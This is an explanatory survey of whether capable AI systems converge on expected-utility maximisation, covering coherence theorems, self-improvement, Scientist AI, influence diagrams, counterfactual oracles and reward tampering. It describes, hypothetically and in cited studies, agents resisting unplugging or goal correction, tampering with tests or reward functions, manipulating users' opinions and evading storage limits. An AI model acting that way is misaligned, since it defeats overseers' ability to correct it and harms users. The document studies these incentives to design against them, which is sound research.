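*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes agents that may lack even this tendency. An absolutist agent has duties that no amount of good can outweigh, such as a duty not to kill, though it ignores very small risks of breaking them. In one example, a man aims a revolver at a woman, with one of its hundred chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her and not pulling it lets many other people die. If an empty chamber is next, pulling only frightens her. A 1% risk of killing her is small enough to ignore, so he should pull for the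 chance of saving the others. But if he knew the loaded chamber was next, his duty would forbid pulling, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to pull. He therefore pulls when he is uncertain, even though he would refuse if he knew either way, which an expected-utility maximiser would never do.

Barrington argues that training need not remove this pattern. If the training process penalises the system for taking too great a risk of killing, even when nobody dies, the system would lose reward by becoming an ordinary maximiser of good outcomes. That seems right, but we could also describe the trained system as maximising expected reward, with a penalty for risky acts. Whether it counts as an exception depends on whether we allow a utility function to cover the risk an act carries as well as its outcome.

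### Agents that do not rank everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the argument at an earlier point. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems that AI safety writers cite and finds that none proves the claim they need, that any agent without a utility function is liable to choose something worse than an available alternative. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves such losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that are sure to lose, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

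An agent that has to choose between two things will choose one, but it can still lack a preference between them, in one of two ways. It may be indifferent, as it would be between two pots of ten dollar bills if adding a dollar to either pot would make it prefer that one. But if it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make it prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Completeness rules out such gaps, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not apply to an agent that has them.

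One money pump targets gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg. Someone offers to swap it for the album, and the agent, having no preference between the two, might agree. Someone then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference here either, so it might agree again and end up with the egg and one dollar less than if it had refused both swaps.

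The agent's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps, and it can protect itself with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg.

Thornley also shows that this policy need never make the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would turn down A for a later choice between B and C only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy then requires the agent to choose C. The agent cannot prefer B to C, because by transitivity C would then also be worse than A, and the agent would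 not have turned down A.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend completeness and the other three axioms. His arguments for the other three assume completeness, as Thornley points out, so they fail if completeness does.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, soon replied to Thornley in the comments that the title *There are no coherence theorems* was misleading, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price, possibly negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, someone would have to pay it to go back to the first. Shah acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only circular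 preferences and does not show that the agent must maximise expected utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about how badly earlier writers had erred. Another commenter thought that a successful attack would need a stronger case against completeness itself, and against other ways of constructing such pumps.

One such case for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can miss out on gains. Suppose an agent wants both money and free time but has no view about how much one is worth in terms of the other, and it refuses any swap it doesn't positively prefer. On Monday it turns down a cleaner who would save it three hours for $10. On Tuesday it turns down $30 for an hour's work. Accepting both offers would have gained it two hours and $20. An agent with a fixed price for an hour would never refuse both. If its price is between about $3.33 and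 $30, it accepts both offers. If its price is higher, it accepts only the cleaner, and if lower, only the work, but in either case it prefers that to accepting both.

An agent with gaps in its preferences could also accept both offers if it knew on Monday about Tuesday's. Thornley's proof assumes this kind of knowledge, and he says that if an agent lacks it, we can blame any loss on its ignorance and not on its preferences. This is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but it is less useful for predicting what AI systems will be like, because real systems seldom know which offers are coming, and training that rewards results will penalise the loss whatever its cause. The strength of this pressure must depend on how often such trade-offs come up. An agent that trades money against time all day would gain a lot by settling on a price, whereas one that chooses between eggs and albums only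 once would gain almost nothing.

So a capable system could still have gaps in its preferences, and they would show in its behaviour. It might keep the egg when offered the album and a dollar, and also keep the album when offered the egg and a dollar. No utility function over possessions fits both refusals. Some proposals for machines that let people switch them off depend on such gaps.

### Every policy maximises something

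One could fit a utility function to those refusals by letting it depend on more than possessions, for example by giving a high number to keeping whatever the agent already has. The axioms allow this, but if utility can depend on anything at all, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility no longer rules out any behaviour.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the construction in one sentence. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks a definite action $\pi(h)$ after each history $h$. Define a utility function that pays 1 at every step where the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and 0 otherwise:

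$$u^{\pi}(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose later steps count for less, with step $t$ given weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. No agent can total more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that follows $\pi$ reaches this maximum in every environment, whatever it believes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the maximum is 10, and departing from $\pi$ only at the third step lowers the total by 0.81. So every such policy is optimal for some utility function.

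In the coin game, a player who always guesses zero heads does badly at winning money but perfectly at guessing zero. Similarly, the taxi passenger who goes round in circles perfectly maximises utility if the goal is to take those taxis in that order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds, because it starts from a fixed list of outcomes. The passenger's preferences are circular only if being in Berkeley before the trip and being there after it count as the same outcome. Thornley's objection also depends on the list, because an agent with gaps in its preferences has no utility function over eggs and albums, but its behaviour maximises one over complete histories.

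In 2018, Shah used this point against a common argument about AI risk. The argument was that a superintelligent system will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, and will therefore gather resources and resist interference, as such maximisers do. Shah replied that a robot that merely twitches also maximises expected utility, as does a machine that always takes the option labelled "A", and neither gathers resources. The worrying behaviour comes from being *goal-directed*, which roughly means steering the world towards certain results across many situations, and the theorems don't show that an intelligent system must be like that. Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but the reasons to expect this concern what people want from AI and how they train it.

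This matters for the limit argument because we cannot predict what a machine will do just from the fact that it is perfectly rational for some utility function or other. Any prediction also requires assumptions about what the machine values.

### Which utility functions should count?

The natural repair is to allow only some utility functions, such as those that depend on how the world turns out and not on the agent's own actions. The behaviour of the taxi passenger and the twitching robot could then no longer be explained as maximising utility. Training often gives some reason to expect preferences about outcomes, because engineers usually reward systems for results. But that reason comes from training and not from the axioms, and Barrington's absolutist shows that engineers could reward something else.

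Another option is to prefer simple utility functions. "Win at chess" is short, and together with a search procedure it predicts thousands of moves. The trivial function $u^{\pi}$ is usually no shorter than the policy, because it has to spell out the whole policy. Ronny Fernandez took this approach in a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Describing the twitching robot as a maximiser takes longer than saying that it will twitch again, and predicts its behaviour no better. This comparison with a plain description is essential, because the machine that always picks "A" has a very short trivial utility function and would pass a test of simplicity alone.

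Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She judges coherence by whether an agent's choices fit the preferences it really has, not ones that an observer could invent for it. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

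In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, then accepts $1 off in return for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant really wants the user to have money and a good membership, and merely weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say it wanted exactly this sequence.

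Grace expects such a change to leave an agent's aims roughly the same. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than come to value some elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue balls more effectively, which makes it more goal-directed. She offers this as a guess and doesn't claim to know how strong the effect is. She notes that humans still make the inconsistent choices about $1 million and $5 million after hundreds of thousands of years. Her reply also applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, and assuming this is close to assuming that they have goals.

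In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. For a given utility function, they take the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than pure chance.

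Their example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to its actual moves is then

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50,$$

compared with $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for guessing at random. Its score is the difference, 0.19. The same method gives scores for other mice:

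| What the mouse does | Score for wanting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but supposing that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict it, so it scores zero. A system also scores zero for any utility function that it has no power to affect. The mouse that runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score, because the measure captures how much behaviour depends on the cheese, whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this mouse a negative score instead.

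The method also works when nobody knows the exact goal. If we suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences, but don't know in what way, we can search over many utility functions that depend on those preferences. But someone still has to choose what the utility functions may depend on. If they may depend on the system's own actions and everything it has observed, they include the trivial function, and every policy that never randomises gets the highest possible score.

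## Do more capable systems move towards the ideal?

The second step of the limit argument is that systems move towards perfect rationality as they become more capable. Three pressures could push them that way. A system might improve itself, training might remove its irrational habits, or customers might prefer systems that act like rational agents. These pressures work under different conditions and lead to different results, though writers often treat them as one.

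### Systems that improve themselves

Suppose a chess program plays 1,000 games a year and wins half of them. If it skips 20 games to improve its search algorithm and then wins 55% of the time, it loses about 10 wins once and gains about 50 every year. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used this kind of advantage to argue that almost any powerful system with a goal will try to change itself, because a better algorithm keeps helping forever.

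A careless change could be just as lasting. If the program replaced its goal of winning at chess with one of winning at checkers, it would waste every later year by its present standards. So the system has a reason to study its own design before altering it, and to state clearly what it is trying to achieve, which its makers may have left implicit in the code. If it has several goals, it also has to decide how much each is worth, which it can do with a utility function. It can then find and remove habits that waste resources by its own standards, such as making the circular trades of a money pump. Omohundro says that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

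Evolution removes irrational behaviour too, but only in situations that arise. Omohundro remembers a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Birds had not lived among shiny bumpers long enough for natural selection to correct this. A self-improving system could look for such weaknesses in itself before anyone exploited them, so Omohundro expects AI systems to become more rational than people.

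He doubts that engineers could prevent it. If they blocked the system's access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against altering itself, it might build another system to do the forbidden computations.

### How far would it go?

In the talk, Omohundro again predicts convergence, but his reasons support a weaker claim. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and expects systems to strive to approximate rational behaviour. He also qualifies his prediction in the talk, saying that a system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

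A departure from perfect rationality is often not worth fixing. Suppose a traveller's circular preferences waste $150 once every ten years, and finding and fixing the flaw would cost $1,000. Over the next fifty years the flaw will cost $750, so the traveller should leave it alone.

Omohundro later described a series of designs, each making the best use of a larger amount of computation. With almost none, the best design does the same thing whatever happens. With a little more, it reacts to what it senses, and then it begins to learn. Further on, it builds models of the world and plans with them, then reasons about its own reasoning, and then redesigns itself completely. Full rationality comes last, and it is extremely expensive. A straightforward calculation of the best action takes on the order of

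$$N\,S^N A^N$$

steps, where $N$ is the number of moments the agent plans for, $S$ the number of things it might sense at each and $A$ the number of actions it might take. With ten possible sensations, ten actions and only 20 moments, that comes to about $2 \times 10^{41}$.

Extra computation usually brings diminishing gains, which is how Omohundro explains why small-brained insects survive alongside mammals. A self-improving system would also do best to stop adding computation when the gain no longer justifies the resources used. It would go further only if computation required fewer resources or its goals gave it more to gain from the extra computation.

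### What the argument takes for granted

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, which is already close to a definition of a rational agent. He also assumes that the system has some ability to predict the effects of its actions and reason about them. It must be able to treat its own design as changeable, and its goal must extend far enough into the future for a repair to help achieve it.

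Deep Blue lacked most of this. It searched for moves that would win the current game, but no chess move could change its program, and its evaluation of positions did not take future games into account. If IBM had made it a hundred times faster, it would have played much better chess but come no closer to examining its own preferences.

David Krueger's 2019 essay on "convergent rationality" is largely about this gap. One of his examples is a program that learns by being corrected. It might, for instance, label photographs of cats and dogs. Some of the photographs are too blurry for anyone to tell which animal they show, so even the best possible program will make mistakes. It could score 100%, though, if the test contained only cats. A system trying to maximise its accuracy score would therefore have a reason to fill the test with cats if it could influence which photographs were included.

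In Krueger's experience, programs trained by the usual methods don't do this even when they have the opportunity. This is because the training method adjusts the program to do better on the photographs it receives, and doesn't calculate how different answers might change which photographs arrive later. If a strong version of convergent rationality were true, enough capacity and training would lead such a program to tamper with its test. Krueger suspects the strong version is wrong, because from an engineer's point of view rationality looks more or less like a design choice. Engineers can build systems that ignore the distant future, or that cannot even consider certain hypotheses.

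Such limits don't always hold. Krueger recalled a case in which a learning system without a memory found a way to store information in its environment. A commenter described a similar case at OpenAI, whose developers believed that a simulated robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. The robot need not have wanted a better memory, because training favoured whatever movements worked, including any that stored information its controller couldn't.

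### Flaws that survive self-improvement

Krueger compares self-improvement with counting to explain how it might stop short of perfect rationality. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite numbers called infinite ordinals, and the first of these, $\omega$, comes after every counting number. Someone who starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 never reaches $\omega$, and so never reaches $\omega + 1$, because adding 1 only gets there from $\omega$. Similarly, an agent might keep making improvements of a kind it already understands forever without arriving at a different way of reasoning.

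Krueger mentions a possible case from decision theory, which a well-known puzzle can illustrate. A very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. It usually ends up with $1,000. If this agent learns that someone will make such a prediction tomorrow, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that takes one box, because the change will affect the prediction. If the prediction was made yesterday, it has no such reason. It therefore adopts a new rule for future predictions and keeps the old one for past predictions. It would take one box in both cases only if it had been a different kind of agent from the start. Philosophers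 still disagree about which kind is rational, so it isn't clear which kind an agent converging on perfect rationality should become.

One commenter on the essay thought that flaws would tend to disappear anyway. The commenter's example was an agent that is rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is prime. When it builds a successor, it doesn't build in this belief, because it expects any competent reasoner to work it out. The successor then finds that 51 is 3 × 17. The commenter admitted that this agent was already almost perfectly rational, and that systems as far from the ideal as humans might not correct themselves like this. Whether a flaw disappears also depends heavily on what the flaw is. An agent that was wrongly certain that opening a particular door would cause a disaster would want its successor to be certain too, in case the successor tried the door.

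Another commenter argued that even a 1% chance of capable systems becoming highly rational would have most of the same practical implications as a much higher chance, so a safety plan that relies on them staying irrational needs strong evidence that they will. This seems a good reason to study perfectly rational agents as a case to prepare for, though it isn't evidence that real systems will resemble them.

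### When an agent gains by changing its goals

Omohundro expects most self-improving systems to protect their utility functions, because a machine whose goal is to win at chess will win less if that goal changes. He allows a few exceptions, including one he credits to Carl Shulman that arises when other agents respond to the system's utility function.

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström have developed this exception at length. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, and both get nothing if they fail. One of them visibly rewrites its utility function so that any share below $80 is a catastrophe. The other agent's best response is probably to offer it $80. The first agent then does well even by its original goal of getting as many dollars as possible. It couldn't have done as well by keeping that goal and acting tough, because the other agent was responding to the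 goals themselves. If both agents make the same change, however, both get nothing.

This works only if the change leads to better outcomes by the old utility function, the agent has a stake in how others treat it, and the others can see at least part of what it values. In a stranger example, a paperclip-maximizing machine expects to meet enemies later. It makes itself hate green paperclips because it expects its enemies to make lots of them to spite it.

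Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think that if competition were so fierce that a slight disadvantage was fatal, agents might give up nearly all of their original goals in favour of ones that influenced their rivals. They would still be maximising expected utility, so this doesn't contradict the claim that systems become more rational. But someone who knew what a system originally valued could no longer be sure what it would maximise later. A system with no serious rivals would have little reason to change its goals.

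### What training selects for

Training can gradually remove habits that hurt a system's performance, even if the system cannot examine itself. It resembles evolution more than deliberate self-improvement because it corrects only the mistakes that come up. A system can therefore become very rational about the tasks it practises but remain irrational about others, like the bird with the bumper.

The effect also depends on what developers reward. They first train language models to predict text people wrote. Most people choose inconsistently between the gambles over $1 million and $5 million described earlier, so a model must reproduce that inconsistency to predict their answers well, and a more capable model would reproduce it more faithfully. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that imitation could also pass on human goals and moral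 flaws.

Training might also produce a system that does its own optimising. Suppose a network is trained to find its way through mazes. It could memorise routes through a thousand mazes but not through billions, whereas a short procedure that searches for a path would work in every maze. Since training tends to find simple solutions more easily than complicated ones, it might produce a network that contains such a procedure, even though nobody put it there. AI safety researchers call this *mesa-optimisation*. Krueger thinks this account is broadly correct, and Rohin Shah, in a draft summary of the essay, called it the strongest argument for convergent rationality.

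The argument gives some reason to expect that systems trained on hard enough tasks will pursue goals, but a network that searches for paths through a maze need not search for better versions of itself. It may also have the wrong goal. If every exit in the training mazes happened to be next to a green door, a network that searched for green doors would earn as much reward as one that searched for exits. This is a problem even for the weaker reading of the limit argument, because an analyst who assumed the network was looking for exits would get its incentives wrong.

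### What customers pay for

In reply to Krueger, Shah repeated that people will probably build goal-directed systems because they want results. Krueger answered that this was a larger source of risk than convergent rationality, but a separate one. This risk would remain even if no system ever tried to improve itself.

The commercial incentive is large. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and they argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems.

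But customers pay for finished work, and they have little reason to pay for perfect rationality. Someone who asks an AI system to book a flight wants a cheap ticket for the right day. If the system also has circular preferences among three cities that the customer will never visit, the customer loses nothing, and finding the flaw would cost the developer money. Some consequences of perfect rationality would even put customers off. For example, Omohundro expects a rational chess robot to resist being unplugged.

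The pressure to be consistent would be stronger on systems that trade against rivals, because, as Omohundro points out, rivals have an incentive to look for inconsistencies to exploit. A trading system might become very consistent about prices, but this wouldn't make it consistent about anything it doesn't trade.

### Capability without agency

If goals and autonomy are design choices, developers might be able to build very capable AI without them. In their review of AGI safety, Everitt and colleagues report that Eric Drexler suggested to them in 2017 that specialised AI tools could take over more and more of AI research and development. One tool might propose designs, for example, while others wrote the code and tested it. The whole process could become superhumanly intelligent even if no part of it was an agent planning to achieve a goal.

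The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern, whom the review also cites, worry that people would not stop at building limited tools. An AI system is more helpful the more tasks people can hand over to it, so competing organisations will be tempted to give their tools more general abilities. A collection of tools might also act as an agent when someone connects them. If one tool proposes designs, another tests them, and the results determine what the first proposes next, the combined system will keep working towards designs that score well on the tests.

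Bengio and colleagues offer a more detailed design called *Scientist AI*. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the ability to affect the world). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that an AI system could escape human control only if it had all three. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but have no goals, and to do nothing except answer questions with probabilities.

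The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and weighs them by Bayesian reasoning, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The way engineers label the data also matters. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system takes it as given that the company said this, but has to estimate whether the claim is true. The aim is for the system to explain what people say without adopting their beliefs and motives.

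In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a requirement called *consequence-invariance*, which means that training must never favour a prediction because of what happens after someone uses it. They aim to deliberately produce the indifference that Krueger noticed in ordinary learning programs, which do not tamper with their test data.

A predictor without goals can still affect the world. Suppose a bank's customers will withdraw their money if the system predicts that the bank will fail, but leave it in their accounts if the system predicts that the bank will survive. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to make. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system to predict what would happen in a world that its answer could not influence.

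The 2026 paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would reward that coordination. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper also specifies what the data labelling must achieve but does not give a finished method for it, so we don't yet know whether Scientist AI would be as capable as its designers hope.

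Scientist AI would be a major exception to the second step of the limit argument. A perfectly rational agent has Bayesian beliefs and a utility function. With more computing power, Scientist AI should come closer to ideal beliefs, but it should not acquire preferences about what happens in the world.

Someone could easily supply that other half. As the 2025 paper explains, a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer, and tell it what happened. Bengio and his co-authors expect people to want agents, so they also propose using the predictor to supervise them. A separate program called a *scaffold* would plan and propose actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance of harm from each action and block any that raised the odds of harm too far above those of doing nothing. For example, if the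 limit were a doubling of the odds, it would block an action that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, because that roughly triples the odds.

So far, people have turned tools into agents, as Bostrom and Gwern predicted. Bengio and colleagues regard a language model trained only to predict human text as having no goals of its own. Developers usually add goals by training the model to follow instructions and win human approval. Even without this training, a suitable scaffold can make the model act as an agent. By early 2025 the leading companies were focusing increasingly on general-purpose agents, which are ordinary commercial products as of late 2026.

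This is good evidence that capable AI will include agents. It is much weaker evidence that those agents will become perfectly rational, because companies would have the same reason to sell agents that kept many of their inconsistencies. It also doesn't show that agents have to be built without a supervising predictor. But a predictor would sometimes block a company's agent from taking actions that a competitor's agent would take, and Bengio and colleagues say that technical safeguards will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

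## How can control be studied without knowing how the machine is built?

The designers of an AI agent may know what they would reward it for, what it could observe and what it could affect before there is any code to inspect. Researchers who study perfectly rational agents start from those three things and ask what the best possible policy would be. If that policy involves deceiving the operator, the designers have a reason to change the setup before anyone builds the agent.

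Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) defend this approach in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. They compare *frameworks*, meaning ways of training a system or of placing it in an environment. They accept that a real agent's behaviour will depend on details such as its training algorithm, but argue that these details can obscure patterns that intelligent systems in the same framework share. An analysis at this level leaves out the learning algorithm, the machine's memory size, its speed and how it represents what it knows.

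Researchers hope to find design principles that hold however capable the agent becomes. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider encrypting or physically isolating the program that computes an agent's reward. They doubt that this would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather design an agent that gains nothing by getting around them.

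The approach follows Dennett in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Many systems stop learning before their release and never receive another reward. Everitt and colleagues call the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction", but they expect it to keep acting as if it were pursuing the reward from training. That expectation can fail, as with the maze network that learned to look for green doors instead of exits. Everitt and colleagues also say this viewpoint tends to hide some safety problems, such as inputs designed to fool an imperfect system.

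### How to draw an agent's situation

Decision analysts have long used *influence diagrams* to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them to work out what an AI system would gain from doing. One example is a program that chooses which posts to show someone and whose objective is to get as many clicks as possible.

The program's choice of posts is a *decision node*, which appears as a square. The number of clicks is a *utility node*, a diamond, and the agent's goal is to make it as high as possible on average. Everything else is a *chance node*, a circle. Here the chance nodes are the user's original opinions, the program's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. In a *causal influence diagram*, a solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a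 decision is an *information link*, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The main chain in this example is

original opinions → model of opinions ⇢ **posts** → later opinions → **clicks**.

The original opinions also affect the later ones directly, and the posts affect the clicks directly. The only information link comes from the model, so the program can base its choice on the model but not on the opinions themselves.

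An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path that follows the arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, so the program may have a reason to change them, for example by showing posts that provoke strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict. The program might also get more clicks if it could change the user's original opinions, but it can't have an instrumental goal to do so because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

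To make this precise, imagine splitting the decision into two copies, one of which affects only the thing in question, $X$, while the other affects everything else. Let $U$ be the agent's utility, and let $U_{X_d}$ be what the utility would be if $X$ responded to some other decision $d$ while everything else stayed the same. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ makes a difference:

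$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

(The full definition also takes into account what the agent has observed.) The proof of the path rule has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, changing the decision does not change $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides are equal.

A path does not prove that there is an incentive, though. Everitt and colleagues show that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of probabilities creates an incentive, but the real probabilities may not. Suppose calm posts get 10 clicks. Angry posts get only 8 by themselves, but they also make the user angrier, which may bring further clicks:

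| Further clicks from anger | Total for angry posts | Best choice | Incentive to influence opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Calm posts | None |
| 1 | 9 | Calm posts | Present, but outweighed |
| 5 | 13 | Angry posts | Present, and it decides the choice |

All three cases have the same diagram, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one is present, how strong it is or whether the agent will act on it. Everitt and colleagues (2019) suggest that nearly all choices of probabilities would create some incentive wherever the arrows allow one. Many of these incentives could still be too weak to matter.

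Designers can use the rule to change an objective. Instead of rewarding the program for real clicks, they could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The user's later opinions would then no longer affect the program's utility, so the program would gain nothing by changing them. The incentive comes back if the model's predictions take into account how earlier posts have changed the user.

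A program can cause harm that it has no incentive to cause. It might spread a false rumour about a company because the rumour gets clicks. If the company's fate has no effect on clicks, the program has no incentive to ruin the company, but it might do so anyway.

The conclusion also depends on the diagram including every arrow that should be there. In *Super Mario World*, certain sequences of button presses make the game run any code the player chooses, so the controller can affect the program that keeps score. Few people drawing a diagram of the game would include an arrow for this.

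### Answers that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can still change the world. For example, a trusted prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail. In the diagram, one arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world, and another leads from there to the reward for being correct. The state of the world therefore lies on a path from the system's decision (its answer) to its utility (the reward).

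Suppose a bank fails 95% of the time if the system predicts failure, and survives 90% of the time if the system predicts survival. The system gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Predicting failure has an expected reward of 0.9 and predicting survival 0.8, so the best policy is to predict failure and cause a bank run.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a *counterfactual oracle*, which Everitt and colleagues explain with their diagrams. After someone submits a question, a biased coin selects one of two modes. In *read mode*, people read the answer, but the system's reward is always 0. This cuts the arrows into the reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing the world. In *reward mode*, nobody reads the answer. Once the facts are known, a machine compares them with the answer and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system would gain by influencing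 the world in this mode, but it can't, because the diagram has no arrow from its answer to the world.

Suppose the bank would survive 90% of the time if nobody read a prediction. In reward mode, predicting survival then has an expected reward of 0.8 and predicting failure −0.8. If the coin selects reward mode only one time in a hundred, the averages over both modes are 0.008 and −0.008. Predicting survival is still the best answer, so people can read 99 answers out of 100. But the system must not be able to detect which mode it is in before it answers. If it could detect read mode, every answer would earn the same reward there, and it would have no incentive to be accurate.

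The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which isn't always what people need to know. If it predicts that a road will be empty tomorrow and every driver reads this, the road may fill up. Someone also has to find out the right answer before the oracle can be rewarded. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking for the best climate policy for the next hundred years, where it would take too long to see whether the advice was good. One alternative is to have two systems debate the question and reward the one that convinces a human judge. This gives a reward immediately, but the winning answer may be wrong.

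Everitt and colleagues expect the counterfactual approach to help with many other incentive problems. Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea for Scientist AI. Their 2026 requirement of consequence-invariance means that a diagram can have no path from a prediction, through people's use of it, to the signal that trains the predictor.

### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward tampering* means gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it. An agent can also exploit a badly chosen reward without tampering. For example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game went round in a small circle hitting the same targets for points instead of trying to win the race. A tampering agent would change how the game counted points.

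Everitt and Hutter, joined in a later version by Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, study tampering in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area}).$$

Each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ should be +1 and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ should be −1. By mistake, the two signs start the wrong way round. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both. Stepping on either of two switch squares reverses one of the signs.

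An ordinary reward-maximising agent with an optimal policy sets both signs to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it earns 3 per step, although the result is worth −1 under the reward function the user intended. In the diagram, a path leads from the agent's action through the reward function to later rewards.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which is to have the agent judge its future plans by the reward function it has now. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that step, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums and Schmidhuber's agent, planning at step $k$, maximises the second:

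$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

At the start of the game, rocks count as +1 and diamonds as −1. By that standard, reversing a sign and collecting everything is worth 1 per step, but collecting only the rocks is worth 2, so stepping on the switch no longer helps.

The agent then has the wrong goal, and whether it lets the user correct this depends on how it plans. One version takes into account that its later choices will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It avoids both the user and the switches, and gathers rocks for the rest of the game. Omohundro's argument that systems protect their utility functions holds for this agent. Another version plans as if it will always keep its present reward function, though it may not. It has no reason to detour around the user, who corrects it as it passes, and it then gathers diamonds. For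 the same reason, it would not protect its reward function from an accident.

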